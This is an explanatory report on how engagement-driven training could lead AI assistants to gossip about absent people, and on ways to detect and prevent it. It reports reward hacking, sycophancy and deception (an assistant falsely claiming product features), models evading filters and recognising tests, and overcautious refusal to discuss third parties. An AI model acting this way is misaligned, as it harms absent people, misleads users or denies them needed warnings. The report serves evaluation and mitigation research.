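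True statements are harder to sue over in the United States, because the usual claim for revealing private facts requires wide publicity, and a remark to Maya alone wouldn't normally count. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives Daniel more recourse. Information about him is his personal data even if it is false or someone else supplied it. He can ask a company for a copy and, subject to exceptions, have it corrected or deleted. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal use may cover Maya, but it doesn't cover the company that provides the assistant.

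These rights would be awkward to use. Daniel would have to guess which of his acquaintances has an assistant that stores information about him. To answer his request, the company might have to search Maya's private conversations and tell him what she had written about him.

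## How to detect gossip and insinuation in a trained assistant

Testers can't find a hint that Daniel is undermining Maya with a word search, as they could find every mention of goblins in ChatGPT's replies. To find out whether training has made an assistant gossip more, they need rules for deciding what counts as gossip and enough replies to detect a rare habit.

### A coding scheme

Brusk, Artstein and Traum (2010), in *Don't tell anyone! Two Experiments on Gossip Conversations*, wanted to build game characters that could gossip believably. They tested three ingredients that earlier researchers had found in transcripts of real gossip:

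- third-person focus, meaning that the talk is about someone absent
- pejorative evaluation, meaning an unfavourable judgment of that person
- substantiating behaviour, meaning something the person did that supports the judgment

In the second experiment, 19 people read 21 dialogues from films and sitcoms, marked the ingredients they found, and said whether each one was gossip.

| Ingredients the reader marked | How often the reader called it gossip |
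|---|---|
| All three | 168 of 193 (87%) |
| Absent person and behaviour, no pejorative evaluation | 33 of 39 (85%) |
| Absent person and pejorative evaluation, no behaviour | 24 of 44 (55%) |
| Absent person only | 14 of 37 (38%) |
| No absent person | 2 of 86 (2%) |

If a dialogue described what the person had done, readers called it gossip almost as often when they saw no open criticism in it as when they saw some. This is encouraging for detecting insinuation, which often consists of mentioning a suggestive fact without stating a judgment. But some of these groups are small, and readers may have decided whether a dialogue was gossip first, then marked features such as open criticism to fit that decision.

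Readers agreed well about third-person focus, with an agreement score of 0.85 out of 1. Their agreement was only about 0.38 on each of the other two ingredients, so a tester should have several people code each reply.

The coders also need to see the whole conversation. In one dialogue, a speaker criticized a man to a woman who was romantically involved with him. Only 7 of the 19 readers called it gossip, probably because it sounded like a warning. When Brusk and colleagues removed the relationship from the scene, all 19 readers called it gossip.

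These ingredients don't distinguish an assistant that answers a question about Daniel from one that brings him up unasked. A scheme for assistants therefore also needs to code whether the remark was unsolicited, whether the assistant framed it as private, and whether the assistant gave a source. For sources, Hua and colleagues used six categories: direct quotation, reported speech, hearsay, documents, first-hand observation and no stated source. A scheme for assistants would need a seventh, the user's own words, because these are often the assistant's only source.

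Their rubric also has useful exclusions, such as neutral mentions, fictional characters and remarks about unspecified groups like "young people". Passing on somebody else's criticism does count, so an assistant can't avoid the label by writing "some of your colleagues might say he's lazy".

Here is the scheme applied to two of the invented replies to Maya, who had asked only for a message about the missed deadline:

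| Code | "Between you and me, Daniel has been interviewing elsewhere since March, and he's stopped pulling his weight." | "Interesting that his delays keep landing on the projects with your name on them. But you know him better than I do." |
|---|---|---|
| Absent person | Daniel | Daniel |
| Pejorative evaluation | Stated | Implied |
| Substantiating behaviour | Job interviews | Repeated delays on Maya's projects |
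| Unsolicited | Yes | Yes |
| Framed as private | Yes | No |
| Stated source | None | None |

To code the implied judgment consistently, coders could write down the worst claim a reasonable reader would take from the reply, such as "Daniel is undermining Maya". They would then decide whether the reply states this claim, implies it, contradicts it or leaves it open. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) uses the same four labels in a dataset of 10,000 passages and 40,000 statements about them. Models trained on it learned to recognize implications, including in other datasets, though a tester would still have to check whether they can recognize them in gossip.

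Coders should also compare the reply with what the user wrote. Maya mentioned one missed deadline, so "keep landing" asserts a pattern she never described. A coder can check this without deciding what the sentence insinuates.

### Scoring matched replies

In the easiest test, a developer adds gossip to a reply and checks whether the reward model scores the new version higher. This requires no users or further training.

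Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. A language model rewrote each reply to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so any polish from rewriting affected both. People also judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgments per pair.

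The reward models preferred sycophantic replies about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time. Three commercial chatbots acting as judges preferred them 75–85% of the time. Testers who use a chatbot in place of users may therefore overestimate how much people enjoy being agreed with, and they could make the same mistake with gossip.

Maya's draft could be written in five versions: plain, sympathetic, openly critical of Daniel, insinuating something about him, or revealing something shared in confidence. The versions should match in length and tone. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases involving length, sycophancy, overconfidence and the styles of particular models. If the gossipy version is also longer or more confident, its score may reflect those differences rather than what it says about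 Daniel.

Even a small preference matters. If a reward model scores one reply higher than another by d, the predicted probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring reply is typically 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), so a gap of 0.3 means a preference of only 57%. Yet if the developer trains on the raw scores, this is the same reward advantage that made a habit twenty times as common in the earlier example. Using human raters to distinguish a 57% preference from an even split would take about 350 pairs, more than three times as many as Bharadwaj and colleagues had for each feature.

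Someone has to think of gossip before running this test. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes that most research on biased reward models either targets one chosen bias or needs the bias specified in advance. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, works with seven predefined attributes, chosen because earlier studies found that features such as length, formatting, confidence and agreement affect scores.

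A developer can also look for features that predict high scores in the model's own replies. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) did this for simulated users who wanted encouragement. Hedging and deflection lowered their ratings, and questions raised them. Careful replies about Daniel often hedge, so they may also score poorly. This method can't reveal much about a move the model rarely makes, but matched replies can.

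### Comparing checkpoints

A high score for gossip matters only if the assistant starts to produce gossip. To check whether it does, the developer can save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and give each one the same conversations.

The test conversations should last several turns. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the share of replies that matched a simulated user's opinion rose from 22% to 71% over the more direct conversations. A one-turn test would have missed most of that increase. The opinions were about debatable topics rather than absent people, so gossip may not build up in the same way. For a fair comparison, every checkpoint should get the same user messages, even if some fit the previous reply badly.

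The prompts could build on *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes 60 disputes from both parties' points of view, using the same facts. A tester could write Daniel's account of the missed deadline as well as Maya's. If the assistant tells Maya that Daniel is unreliable and tells Daniel that Maya is unreasonable, it is fitting its verdict to the user.

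The study that used those disputes measured the probability that each model gave to answering "You" or "Them", rather than having the models write out verdicts. A tester with access to a model's probabilities could do the same for "between you and me". This would reveal a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% without any sampling, but only for phrases and positions chosen beforehand. To catch remarks that nobody anticipated, the tester has to generate replies and read them.

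### How many replies it takes

Reading that many replies requires a judge model, and judges make mistakes. Suppose that 0.2% of replies contain gossip, and that a judge catches 90% of these and clears 99% of the rest. In 100,000 replies, it would flag 180 of the 200 gossipy ones and 998 innocent ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be right. For 90% of its flags to be right, the judge would have to clear 99.98% of innocent replies.

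Subtracting the expected false alarms would solve the problem only if testers knew the judge's accuracy more precisely than they are likely to. The judge would flag 1.18% of replies, and a tester who knew its error rates could work back to the true figure of 0.2%. But if the judge cleared 98.9% of gossip-free replies instead of 99%, the same number of flags would imply that only 0.09% of replies contained gossip.

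Comparing two checkpoints also takes many replies. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed from each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the formula gives about 23,500 replies per checkpoint, assuming every reply is coded correctly. If the judge above codes the replies and nobody checks its flags, the number grows to about 222,000, because false alarms make the difference harder to detect. If people read every flag and always decide correctly, about 26,000 replies per checkpoint are enough, with roughly 600 flags to read.

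Using several judge models could reduce the number of conversations people have to read. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, four models judged the same 300 conversations. All four agreed on 70% of them, and at least three agreed on 91%. People could concentrate on the disputed cases, but they should still check some of the unanimous ones because the models may make the same mistakes.

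The formula also treats replies as independent. Replies to the same prompt resemble each other, so 23,500 replies to 50 prompts provide much less information than 23,500 replies to different prompts.

The test needs fewer replies if the prompts invite gossip. If such prompts raise the two rates to 1% and 2%, about 2,300 replies per checkpoint are enough. But the result would show only that training changed the model, not how often ordinary users encounter the habit.

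### Sampling real conversations

To measure that, a company has to look at real conversations. Sharma and colleagues had models read the conversations and published only summaries. This is the most expensive test because it requires large volumes of text and strict privacy controls.

A filter that takes little compute can reduce the number of transcripts a model has to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million internal transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases where Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of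 the four. A filter for gossip could pass on any conversation where the assistant mentions a private person other than the user.

The company also has to check what the filter throws away. If reviewers read 1,000 discarded conversations and find no gossip, the rate among the discards could still be as high as 0.3%. It would take less work to add a few hundred invented gossipy conversations to the data and count how many get through the filter.

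Privacy tools that summarize conversations can leave out insinuations. A summary of Maya's conversation might read "the assistant helped draft a message to a colleague", which omits the hint about Daniel. The judge should therefore code the full text inside the protected system before any tool summarizes it. The published results should conceal Daniel's identity as carefully as Maya's, because he never agreed to be in the data.

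### What existing tools cover and miss

Standard sycophancy tests missed the manipulation that Williams and colleagues trained into their chatbot, and existing tools aren't designed to find gossip either.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for manipulative design with 660 prompts in six categories: brand bias, user retention, sycophancy, anthropomorphism, harmful generation and "sneaking". None of these categories is about absent people. An assistant that used Daniel's secrets to hold Maya's attention might be caught under user retention, but only if a prompt happened to give it the opportunity. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues) has since extended the benchmark.

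*ELEPHANT* (2025) comes closer because it uses personal advice. It measures "social sycophancy", which means protecting the user's self-image too much, by affirming it or by avoiding correction. The current version scores four behaviours: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing, and taking the user's side in a moral conflict whichever side that is. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) applies *ELEPHANT* to romantic advice, where there is nearly always an absent partner. But all four scores concern how the model treats the user, so a reply that tells Maya she did nothing wrong could get the same scores whether or not it also calls Daniel a narcissist.

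*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) makes this gap explicit. It instructs the judge model to base its decision only on whether the reply blames the user, "not on judgments of other parties in the conflict". That makes sense for a study of sycophancy. Researchers could fill the gap with little extra work by running the same replies through a second judge that codes only what they contain about the other party.

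The choice of interface also matters. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that companies commonly optimize consumer apps for warmth, supportiveness and rapport, while researchers often test models through the developer interface. A tester who wants to know what Maya would see should use the app.

Automated auditors are more flexible. In Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, one model plays the user and simulates any tools, another is the target, and a third scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes 181 starting scenarios. Some give the target private information that could exonerate another person, but that tests whether it would reveal a secret for a good reason. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on which scenarios the library contains. The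 nonprofit Meridian Labs took over Petri in May 2026, with the release of version 3.0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). *ANCHOR* (2026) extends automated auditing to agents that work through a command line, which is further from Maya's situation.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is better suited to counting how often a model gossips. The tester describes one behaviour, and Bloom invents scenarios, simulates the conversations and scores each from 1 to 10. The best judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. The researchers also secretly instructed models to show ten odd habits, and Bloom could distinguish nine of these models from ordinary ones. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as much. A tester should first check that Bloom can detect a model instructed to gossip,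 because a low score means little without that check.

Bloom's published tests used 100 conversations at a time. If gossip appeared in 0.2% of conversations, a test that size would have an 82% chance of missing it, so the scenarios would have to provoke it. The choice of model to play the user also matters, since one barely brought out a habit that others brought out easily. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that Petri's results can also depend on what information the auditor gets.

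*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives Petri a separate instruction and scoring guide for each failure, and a gossip audit could adapt this method. The auditor invents a new scenario each time, and the judge scores the worst moment in the conversation. For gossip, a score of 1 could mean that the assistant helped without any unnecessary remark about the third party, 5 that it insinuated something, and 10 that it volunteered a damaging secret in confidence. The guide should not reward an assistant for refusing to discuss absent people, because such an assistant couldn't warn a user about an abusive partner.

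Any of these tests may underestimate how much a model gossips, because models now often suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts.

### The missing experiment

None of these tests would show whether rewarding approval or return visits causes gossip. That requires training copies of one base model on different rewards. Every copy would get the same prompts, the same penalty for drifting from the original, and the same reward for completing the task correctly. The arms would then differ in one respect:

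- The neutral arm gets only the reward for the task.
- The approval arm also gets a reward for replies that a reward model expects users to give a thumbs-up.
- The return arm also gets a reward for replies that a reward model expects to bring users back within a week.

Companies already use similar combinations. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a live product whose main reward comes from a preference model, with smaller contributions from models that predict users' behaviour. It reports that user signals remain noisy even after extensive filtering, so the return arm would need a lot of data.

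Real users have to supply these signals, but an experimenter can't ethically leak secrets about users' real colleagues. Instead, participants could spend two weeks doing paid work in small remote teams, with an assistant that can search the team's mail and calendar. Some teammates would be actors, and the experimenters would plant invented secrets about them, such as a job search. Participants would have to work with these teammates the next day, which is more realistic than rating a paragraph about a stranger. The experimenters would tell participants about the deception at the end.

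In the first round, the experimenters would randomly assign participants to an assistant that sometimes gossips about a teammate, one that sympathizes without gossiping, or one that does neither. This would show whether people reward gossip. Detecting a rise in the return rate from 30% to 35% would require about 1,400 people per group. The experimenters would then train the reward models on the participants' reactions. Because these data would contain far more gossip than a company's ordinary data, they should also do a run without the planted remarks.

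Training takes more conversations than volunteers can provide, so simulated users would supply the rest. Unlike the simulator that Williams and colleagues used, this one should get no instructions about which replies to reward, and the experimenters should check that its choices match real people's on held-out pairs of replies. The trained models would then talk to both new participants and simulated users.

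The main result would be the number of unsolicited disclosures per 1,000 replies. A reply would count if it revealed something about a teammate that the participant hadn't mentioned, hadn't asked about and didn't need for the task. Software could find many of the planted secrets, while human coders who don't know which arm a reply came from would look for made-up claims and insinuations. Some test conversations should be about family or friends, to show whether the behavior also occurs outside work contexts.

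The experimenters should also measure whether gossip influences participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports experiments with people in the US, Britain and India, separates how often a model manipulates from how much the manipulation changes beliefs and behaviour. For gossip, the second measure could be how much participants trust the teammate afterwards.

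Each arm needs several independent training runs. Tens of thousands of replies can be enough to show that two particular models differ, but with only one run per arm, a model might have picked up the habit by chance.

An increase in disclosures in the approval or return arm but not in the neutral one would be strong evidence that the reward caused the increase. If disclosures increased equally in all three, the cause would more likely be further training of any kind. No increase would be harder to interpret, because users might not have rewarded gossip or the model might never have produced any during training. An extra arm with a small, direct bonus for gossip would help. If gossip increased only in that arm, the model could learn to gossip, but users' signals hadn't taught it to.

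## Training changes that would remove the incentive

If users do reward gossip, a developer could stop training on their reactions, change how the reward treats gossip, train the model to follow a written standard of conduct, or restrict what the assistant can bring up. Lawmakers could require some of these changes. Nobody appears to have tested these remedies on gossip, so the evidence comes from related habits such as flattery and overselling.

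### Dropping engagement from rewards and releases

The simplest remedy is to leave hearts, thumbs and return visits out of the reward. Meta's experiment suggests that an assistant trained this way loses little except the reactions themselves. The version with no weight on hearts had the highest helpfulness score and the fewest out-of-place goodbyes.

Removing a reward is less effective once the model has learned the habit it encouraged. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins outlasted the reward behind it, partly because earlier models' replies had entered the training data. A developer who found that an assistant had learned to gossip would also have to remove the gossip from the training data, or go back to a version of the model from before the habit appeared.

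Release decisions need the same change, because an A/B test can select a version that gossips even if nobody trained it to. A company could still use live tests to catch crashes and failed tasks without choosing versions by how often users return. Georgetown Law (2025) published similar proposals by three former US consumer-protection officials. They want companies to separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety, and to stop executive pay from rewarding sycophantic designs that raise retention. They also call for audits to check whether training data rewards agreement or flattery. The officials doubt that companies will make these changes voluntarily, since doing so may conflict with how the companies make money.

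OpenAI has made a partial commitment. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes an intention to optimize replies for user benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" is vague enough that if Maya returns every morning for news of Daniel and rates the replies highly, a product team could easily count that as a benefit.

Dropping user signals would leave the preferences of paid annotators in place. Shapira and colleagues found that other reward models can favour agreement too. The developer would also lose useful information, because a thumbs-down often means the answer was wrong.

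A company can instead target one habit directly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say that a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". This phrasing resembles the "one more thing" that kept people chatting in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. OpenAI didn't report how common the teasers had been or why the model produced them. If a reward caused them and is still in place, the model could learn another way to keep people chatting.

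### Ratings made with hindsight

Maya might enjoy a remark about Daniel when she hears it but regret acting on it a few days later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting ratings after the consequences are known. The paper argues that an immediate rating reflects what the user expects to happen, and that an assistant can raise those expectations without improving the outcome.

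An ordinary rating estimates the total benefit the user can expect from what follows the conversation, based on the user's beliefs about the world, which the assistant can influence. A hindsight rating replaces those beliefs with outcomes sampled from a separate simulator, typically a language model. The simulator predicts how the user's decision turns out without access to what the assistant told the user. Its predictions may be wrong, but the assistant can't earn a higher rating by misleading it.

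Liang and colleagues tested this mainly with a shopping assistant, using small Llama models. The assistant could see each product's features, but the simulated shopper couldn't. When the reward came from ratings at the end of the chat, satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' actual benefit fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When raters learned whether the purchase had met the shopper's needs before giving their ratings, both satisfaction and benefit rose.

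The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained assistants:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally at the end of the chat, so an A/B test based on thumbs-up ratings would probably have found no difference between them.

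Some of the improvement carried over to tasks outside shopping. On a privacy test, the original model refused 62% of the time, compared with 58% after training on immediate ratings and 71% after training on hindsight ratings. Sycophancy hardly changed, going from 0.685 in the original model to 0.667 after hindsight training.

Gossip is harder to simulate than shopping because a simulator can't check whether Daniel is job-hunting the way anyone can look up whether a television has 8K resolution. It could still predict that Maya will confront him and that they will work together less well afterwards. Users who regretted acting on Claude's verdicts gave low ratings, which offers some support for the idea.

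A more serious limitation is that U covers only the user. If the assistant leaks Daniel's job search and Maya uses the news to get his best project, she may rate the reply even higher in hindsight. The method should therefore work better against false gossip than against true secrets. A developer could also show raters what happens to Daniel and train on Maya's benefit plus some fraction of his, but a large enough gain for Maya would still outweigh the harm to Daniel.

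### Penalties and limits

The same problem affects any penalty with a fixed size. Suppose a developer is choosing between three versions of an assistant, and deducts half a point from the engagement score for every unneeded disclosure per 1,000 replies. The numbers here are invented:

| Version | Engagement score | Disclosures per 1,000 replies | Score after penalty | Within a limit of 1 per 1,000 |
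|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50 | 0 | 50 | Yes |
| Friendly | 54 | 1 | 53.5 | Yes |
| Gossipy | 65 | 12 | 59 | No |

With the penalty, the gossipy version wins easily. With a hard constraint of one disclosure per 1,000 replies, the developer must reject it and choose the friendly version. A penalty of more than one point per disclosure would also make the friendly version win, because the gossipy version gains 11 points from 11 extra disclosures. But if the next gossipy version scored 90, the penalty would have to exceed 3.3 points per disclosure. The hard constraint excludes both gossipy versions without adjustment.

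Reinforcement learning can enforce a limit by changing the penalty as it goes. After each round, the developer measures the rate of disclosures g, compares it with the limit c, and updates the penalty λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(g − c))

Here η sets the size of each step. The penalty keeps rising as long as the assistant discloses too much, no matter how much users enjoy the disclosures.

Suppose a habit starts in 0.1% of replies and has a reward advantage of 0.3, with a drift penalty of β = 0.1. Under the formula for how a habit spreads, a fixed penalty of 0.3 cancels the advantage, and the habit stays at 0.1%. If the advantage turns out to be 0.7, the same penalty leaves k = 4, and the habit grows to 5.2%. An adjustable penalty that limits the habit to 0.1% of replies would rise to about 0.7 and bring the habit back down.

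A limit on the average rate of disclosures still permits some gossip. At one disclosure per 1,000 replies, an assistant that writes 100 million replies a day would make 100,000 disclosures a day. A stricter version blocks each reply that contains a disclosure, but software can do this reliably only for disclosures it can recognize, such as a fact from a file marked confidential.

Either approach also depends on the judge that counts disclosures. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of replies containing no disclosure would count 10 disclosures per 1,000 replies from a model that makes none. With a limit of 1 per 1,000, the penalty would keep rising, and the model could most easily avoid it by never mentioning other people. Any insinuation that the judge misses would go unpenalized. The filters that Williams and colleagues tried had this weakness, and their chatbot sometimes learned subtler ways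 to please users.

### Written standards for the model

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when this isn't in the user's interest. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about the user's wellbeing is engaging.

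This would discourage cliffhangers about Daniel, but the comparison with a friend doesn't clearly exclude gossip, because trusted friends often gossip and research on people suggests that they sometimes grow closer by doing it. The constitution's warnings about flattery, manipulation and isolating the user are more useful here, though a mild remark about a colleague may involve none of these.

The constitution distinguishes between people whose instructions Claude should follow, such as the user, and others whose interests and wellbeing it should still consider. Askell and colleagues' examples of the second group include the other party in a negotiation and someone a user is talking to through Claude as a translator. Unlike them, Daniel isn't taking part in the conversation, so his protection depends more on the general instruction that Claude be ethical and avoid harm.

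OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) comes closer to the case of Maya and Daniel. It includes a rule against "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals". In the accompanying example, a user hates a coworker who types slowly, and the assistant is supposed to sympathize with the frustration rather than mock the coworker. But the rule is a default that a user can override by asking for an insult. It also barely covers the hint that Daniel's delays "keep landing" on Maya's projects, which is too polite to count as abuse.

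A stricter rule, which users can't override, forbids relationships with the assistant that weaken the user's human ones. When a user says that their friends never understand them, the rejected reply agrees that "People can let you down" and suggests relying on the assistant instead. Because that reply builds a bond by criticizing absent people, this rule is the closest the document comes to banning gossip as a way to gain closeness. But the rule is meant to protect the user, so an assistant that criticized one colleague while encouraging Maya to see her other friends would probably comply.

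OpenAI tells the model not to provide sensitive personal data and to treat unlabelled content as confidential by default. Its detailed confidentiality instructions mostly cover where a user's or developer's material may go, with less guidance on whether the assistant should volunteer something from Maya's own mailbox to Maya. OpenAI also lets the model rework private information that a user supplies, such as by extracting names and phone numbers from an alumni directory, because the user already has them.

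These passages date from October 2025, and OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI says an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. If Maya asks why Daniel is sabotaging her, the update could help him by leading the assistant to point out that one missed deadline doesn't show that he is.

A published standard affects a model only if the company trains on it. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. A model could write examples of tactful replies about colleagues, and training could reward the replies that best follow the constitution. OpenAI also trains its models to follow its Model Spec and has released test scenarios that cover as many of the spec's rules as possible. It reports broad improvement across successive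 models, though part of that improvement comes from testing older models against newer rules.

OpenAI also acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that the document forbids, which is the main weakness of relying on a written standard. If users' approval still counts in the reward, it can train the model to depart from the text, and a general instruction to be considerate may be too vague to prevent this. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested was almost neutral towards disempowering replies. A sentence that specifically discourages unsolicited, discrediting remarks about absent people would give the ranking model a clearer standard to apply.

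### Persona vectors

A developer can also look for the habit inside the model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Some personality traits correspond roughly to a direction in these numbers, which researchers call a persona vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to find one automatically from a plain description of the trait. The vector is the difference between the average activations of two groups of replies, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't:

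v = average(h with trait) − average(h without trait)

Here h stands for the activations at a chosen point in the model. For gossip, the description might be "volunteers discrediting remarks about people who aren't present". The developer could measure how closely each new checkpoint's activations align with the corresponding direction on ordinary prompts. A steady rise during training on user feedback would be an early warning, perhaps before gossip appeared in responses often enough to count.

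The same vector, v, can also be used to restrain the trait while the model is running, without retraining. Replacing the activations h with h + α·v, where α is negative, shifts them away from gossip. This could be a useful stopgap while a company looks for the reward that caused the problem.

It wouldn't remove that reward, though, and the next round of training might teach the assistant to gossip in ways the vector doesn't suppress. Gossipy replies also tend to be chatty and sympathetic, so carelessly chosen examples might produce a vector for warmth, and suppressing it would make the assistant cold. The developer should build the two groups from replies that match in tone and differ only in what they contain about the third party. Even then, strong suppression might remove justified warnings along with gossip, because both criticize someone absent.

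### Limits on memory and connected accounts

Product designers can reduce the information an assistant has available for gossip. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024) describes an assistant that fills in forms from a user's personal data. Before sharing a detail, it writes an "information flow card" listing the people involved, the data and the context, then decides whether the task requires it. A job application, for example, would need different details from a medical form.

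That design protects the user's own data, but the same check could apply to facts about other people. In the team calendar example, the card would record that the subject is Daniel, the information concerns his health, and Maya wants a new deadline. The assistant would then not mention the hospital.

Several product rules could support this check:

- The software retrieves stored notes about a person only when the user mentions them or the task involves them.
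- Each fact keeps a label showing where it came from and how sensitive it is. OpenAI suggests such labels for data that passes between tools.
- Messages that the assistant sends on its own initiative contain nothing about a third party beyond practical details such as availability, unless the user faces a serious risk.

Enforcing these rules in the software that retrieves information would be better than putting them in the model's instructions, because the model can't include a fact in its reply if it never receives it. In *PrivacyBench*, assistants told to protect privacy still retrieved the secrets.

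Asking the user for permission would help much less. Before one of OpenAI's personal agents buys something, the user reviews the purchase and authorizes it with a method such as Face ID (OpenAI, *Mga note ng pag-release*, 2026). This works for payments because the user's own money is at risk. If the agent asked Maya whether she wanted to hear something private about Daniel, her yes would approve a harm to him, and the question itself would make her curious.

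These limits apply only to information the assistant has stored or can look up. It could still invent a rumour, or turn Maya's own complaint into a harsher judgment. The limits would also do little if she asked what her mailbox contained about Daniel.

### What the law requires

Laws on companion chatbots mainly protect users. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has similar requirements and adds protections for minors, including reminders to take a break.

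An early version of the California bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. It would have been the provision most relevant to engagement optimization, although it too was meant to protect users. The final law lets people sue over injuries caused by a violation, but Daniel would struggle to show that a missing break reminder had damaged his reputation.

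Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to that person or to "another person", which could include Daniel. He would have to show that the assistant had seriously impaired Maya's ability to make an informed decision, and that significant harm was at least reasonably likely. An assistant that persuaded her to report him for something he hadn't done might meet this test, but one that used a half-told secret to keep her chatting for five more minutes almost certainly wouldn't.

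In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but its powers concern harm to consumers. Even the proposals from Georgetown Law have this focus. For example, they would have companies notify users who had received harmful sycophantic replies, but not the people those replies were about.

Privacy law is the main exception, because it gives rights to the person the data describes. Stanford HAI's *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* calls existing frameworks, including the GDPR, "fundamentally incompatible" with how companies build these models, and concludes that the public largely depends on developers to protect its privacy voluntarily. This criticism is most convincing for facts a model learned in training, which are hard to find and delete. A page about Daniel in an agent's memory is an ordinary record, and he could ask the company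 to correct or erase it if he knew it existed. Requiring companies to tell people when an agent keeps such a page would help him more than reminding Maya again that she is talking to a machine, though the notice would also reveal something about her.

### The cost of silence

Training an assistant never to discuss absent people would be the easiest way to eliminate gossip, but it would fail users who need help with someone dangerous or dishonest. *Recognition Without Authorization* found that assistants can already be reluctant to name abuse that the community recognized immediately. The higher refusal rate after hindsight training is also ambiguous, because a model can improve on a privacy test by refusing requests it should answer.

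Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe. They also warn that if Claude learned to recommend professional help even when this didn't serve the user, it might come to see itself as caring more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to. A blunt ban on discussing third parties could have the same effect, and might make Claude more cautious about medical or legal questions too.

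A better aim is for the assistant to judge the conduct the user describes without guessing at character or motives. If Maya's partner tracks her phone and stops her from seeing friends, the assistant can tell her that this is controlling behaviour and can get worse. It doesn't need to diagnose him as a narcissist. It should also acknowledge that it has heard only her account, without using that as an excuse to say nothing.

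Developers should therefore measure two errors, unfounded judgments and missed warnings. The test could use pairs of similar situations in which only one calls for a warning:

| Subject | The assistant should warn the user | The assistant should not condemn the person |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | Monitors her location and restricts her friendships | Forgot their anniversary |
| Money | A stranger promises to double her savings by Friday | A friend is slow to repay a small loan |
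| Manager | Tells her to record hours she didn't work | Sends emails late at night |

People who work with abuse victims, fraud cases and employment disputes could decide which warnings are necessary. Other raters should read each reply from the absent person's point of view and mark anything the user's account doesn't support. Developers would need to measure both unfounded judgments and missed warnings, because an assistant that refused to discuss anyone would make no unfounded judgments but would miss nearly every warning.

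The developer should keep the two rates separate. In a combined score, a large fall in gossip could outweigh a smaller rise in missed warnings about violence, just as a large gain in engagement can outweigh disclosures. A limit on each rate would prevent this. The developer could then strengthen a remedy gradually, for example by making α more negative, and stop before the assistant begins to omit warnings it used to give.
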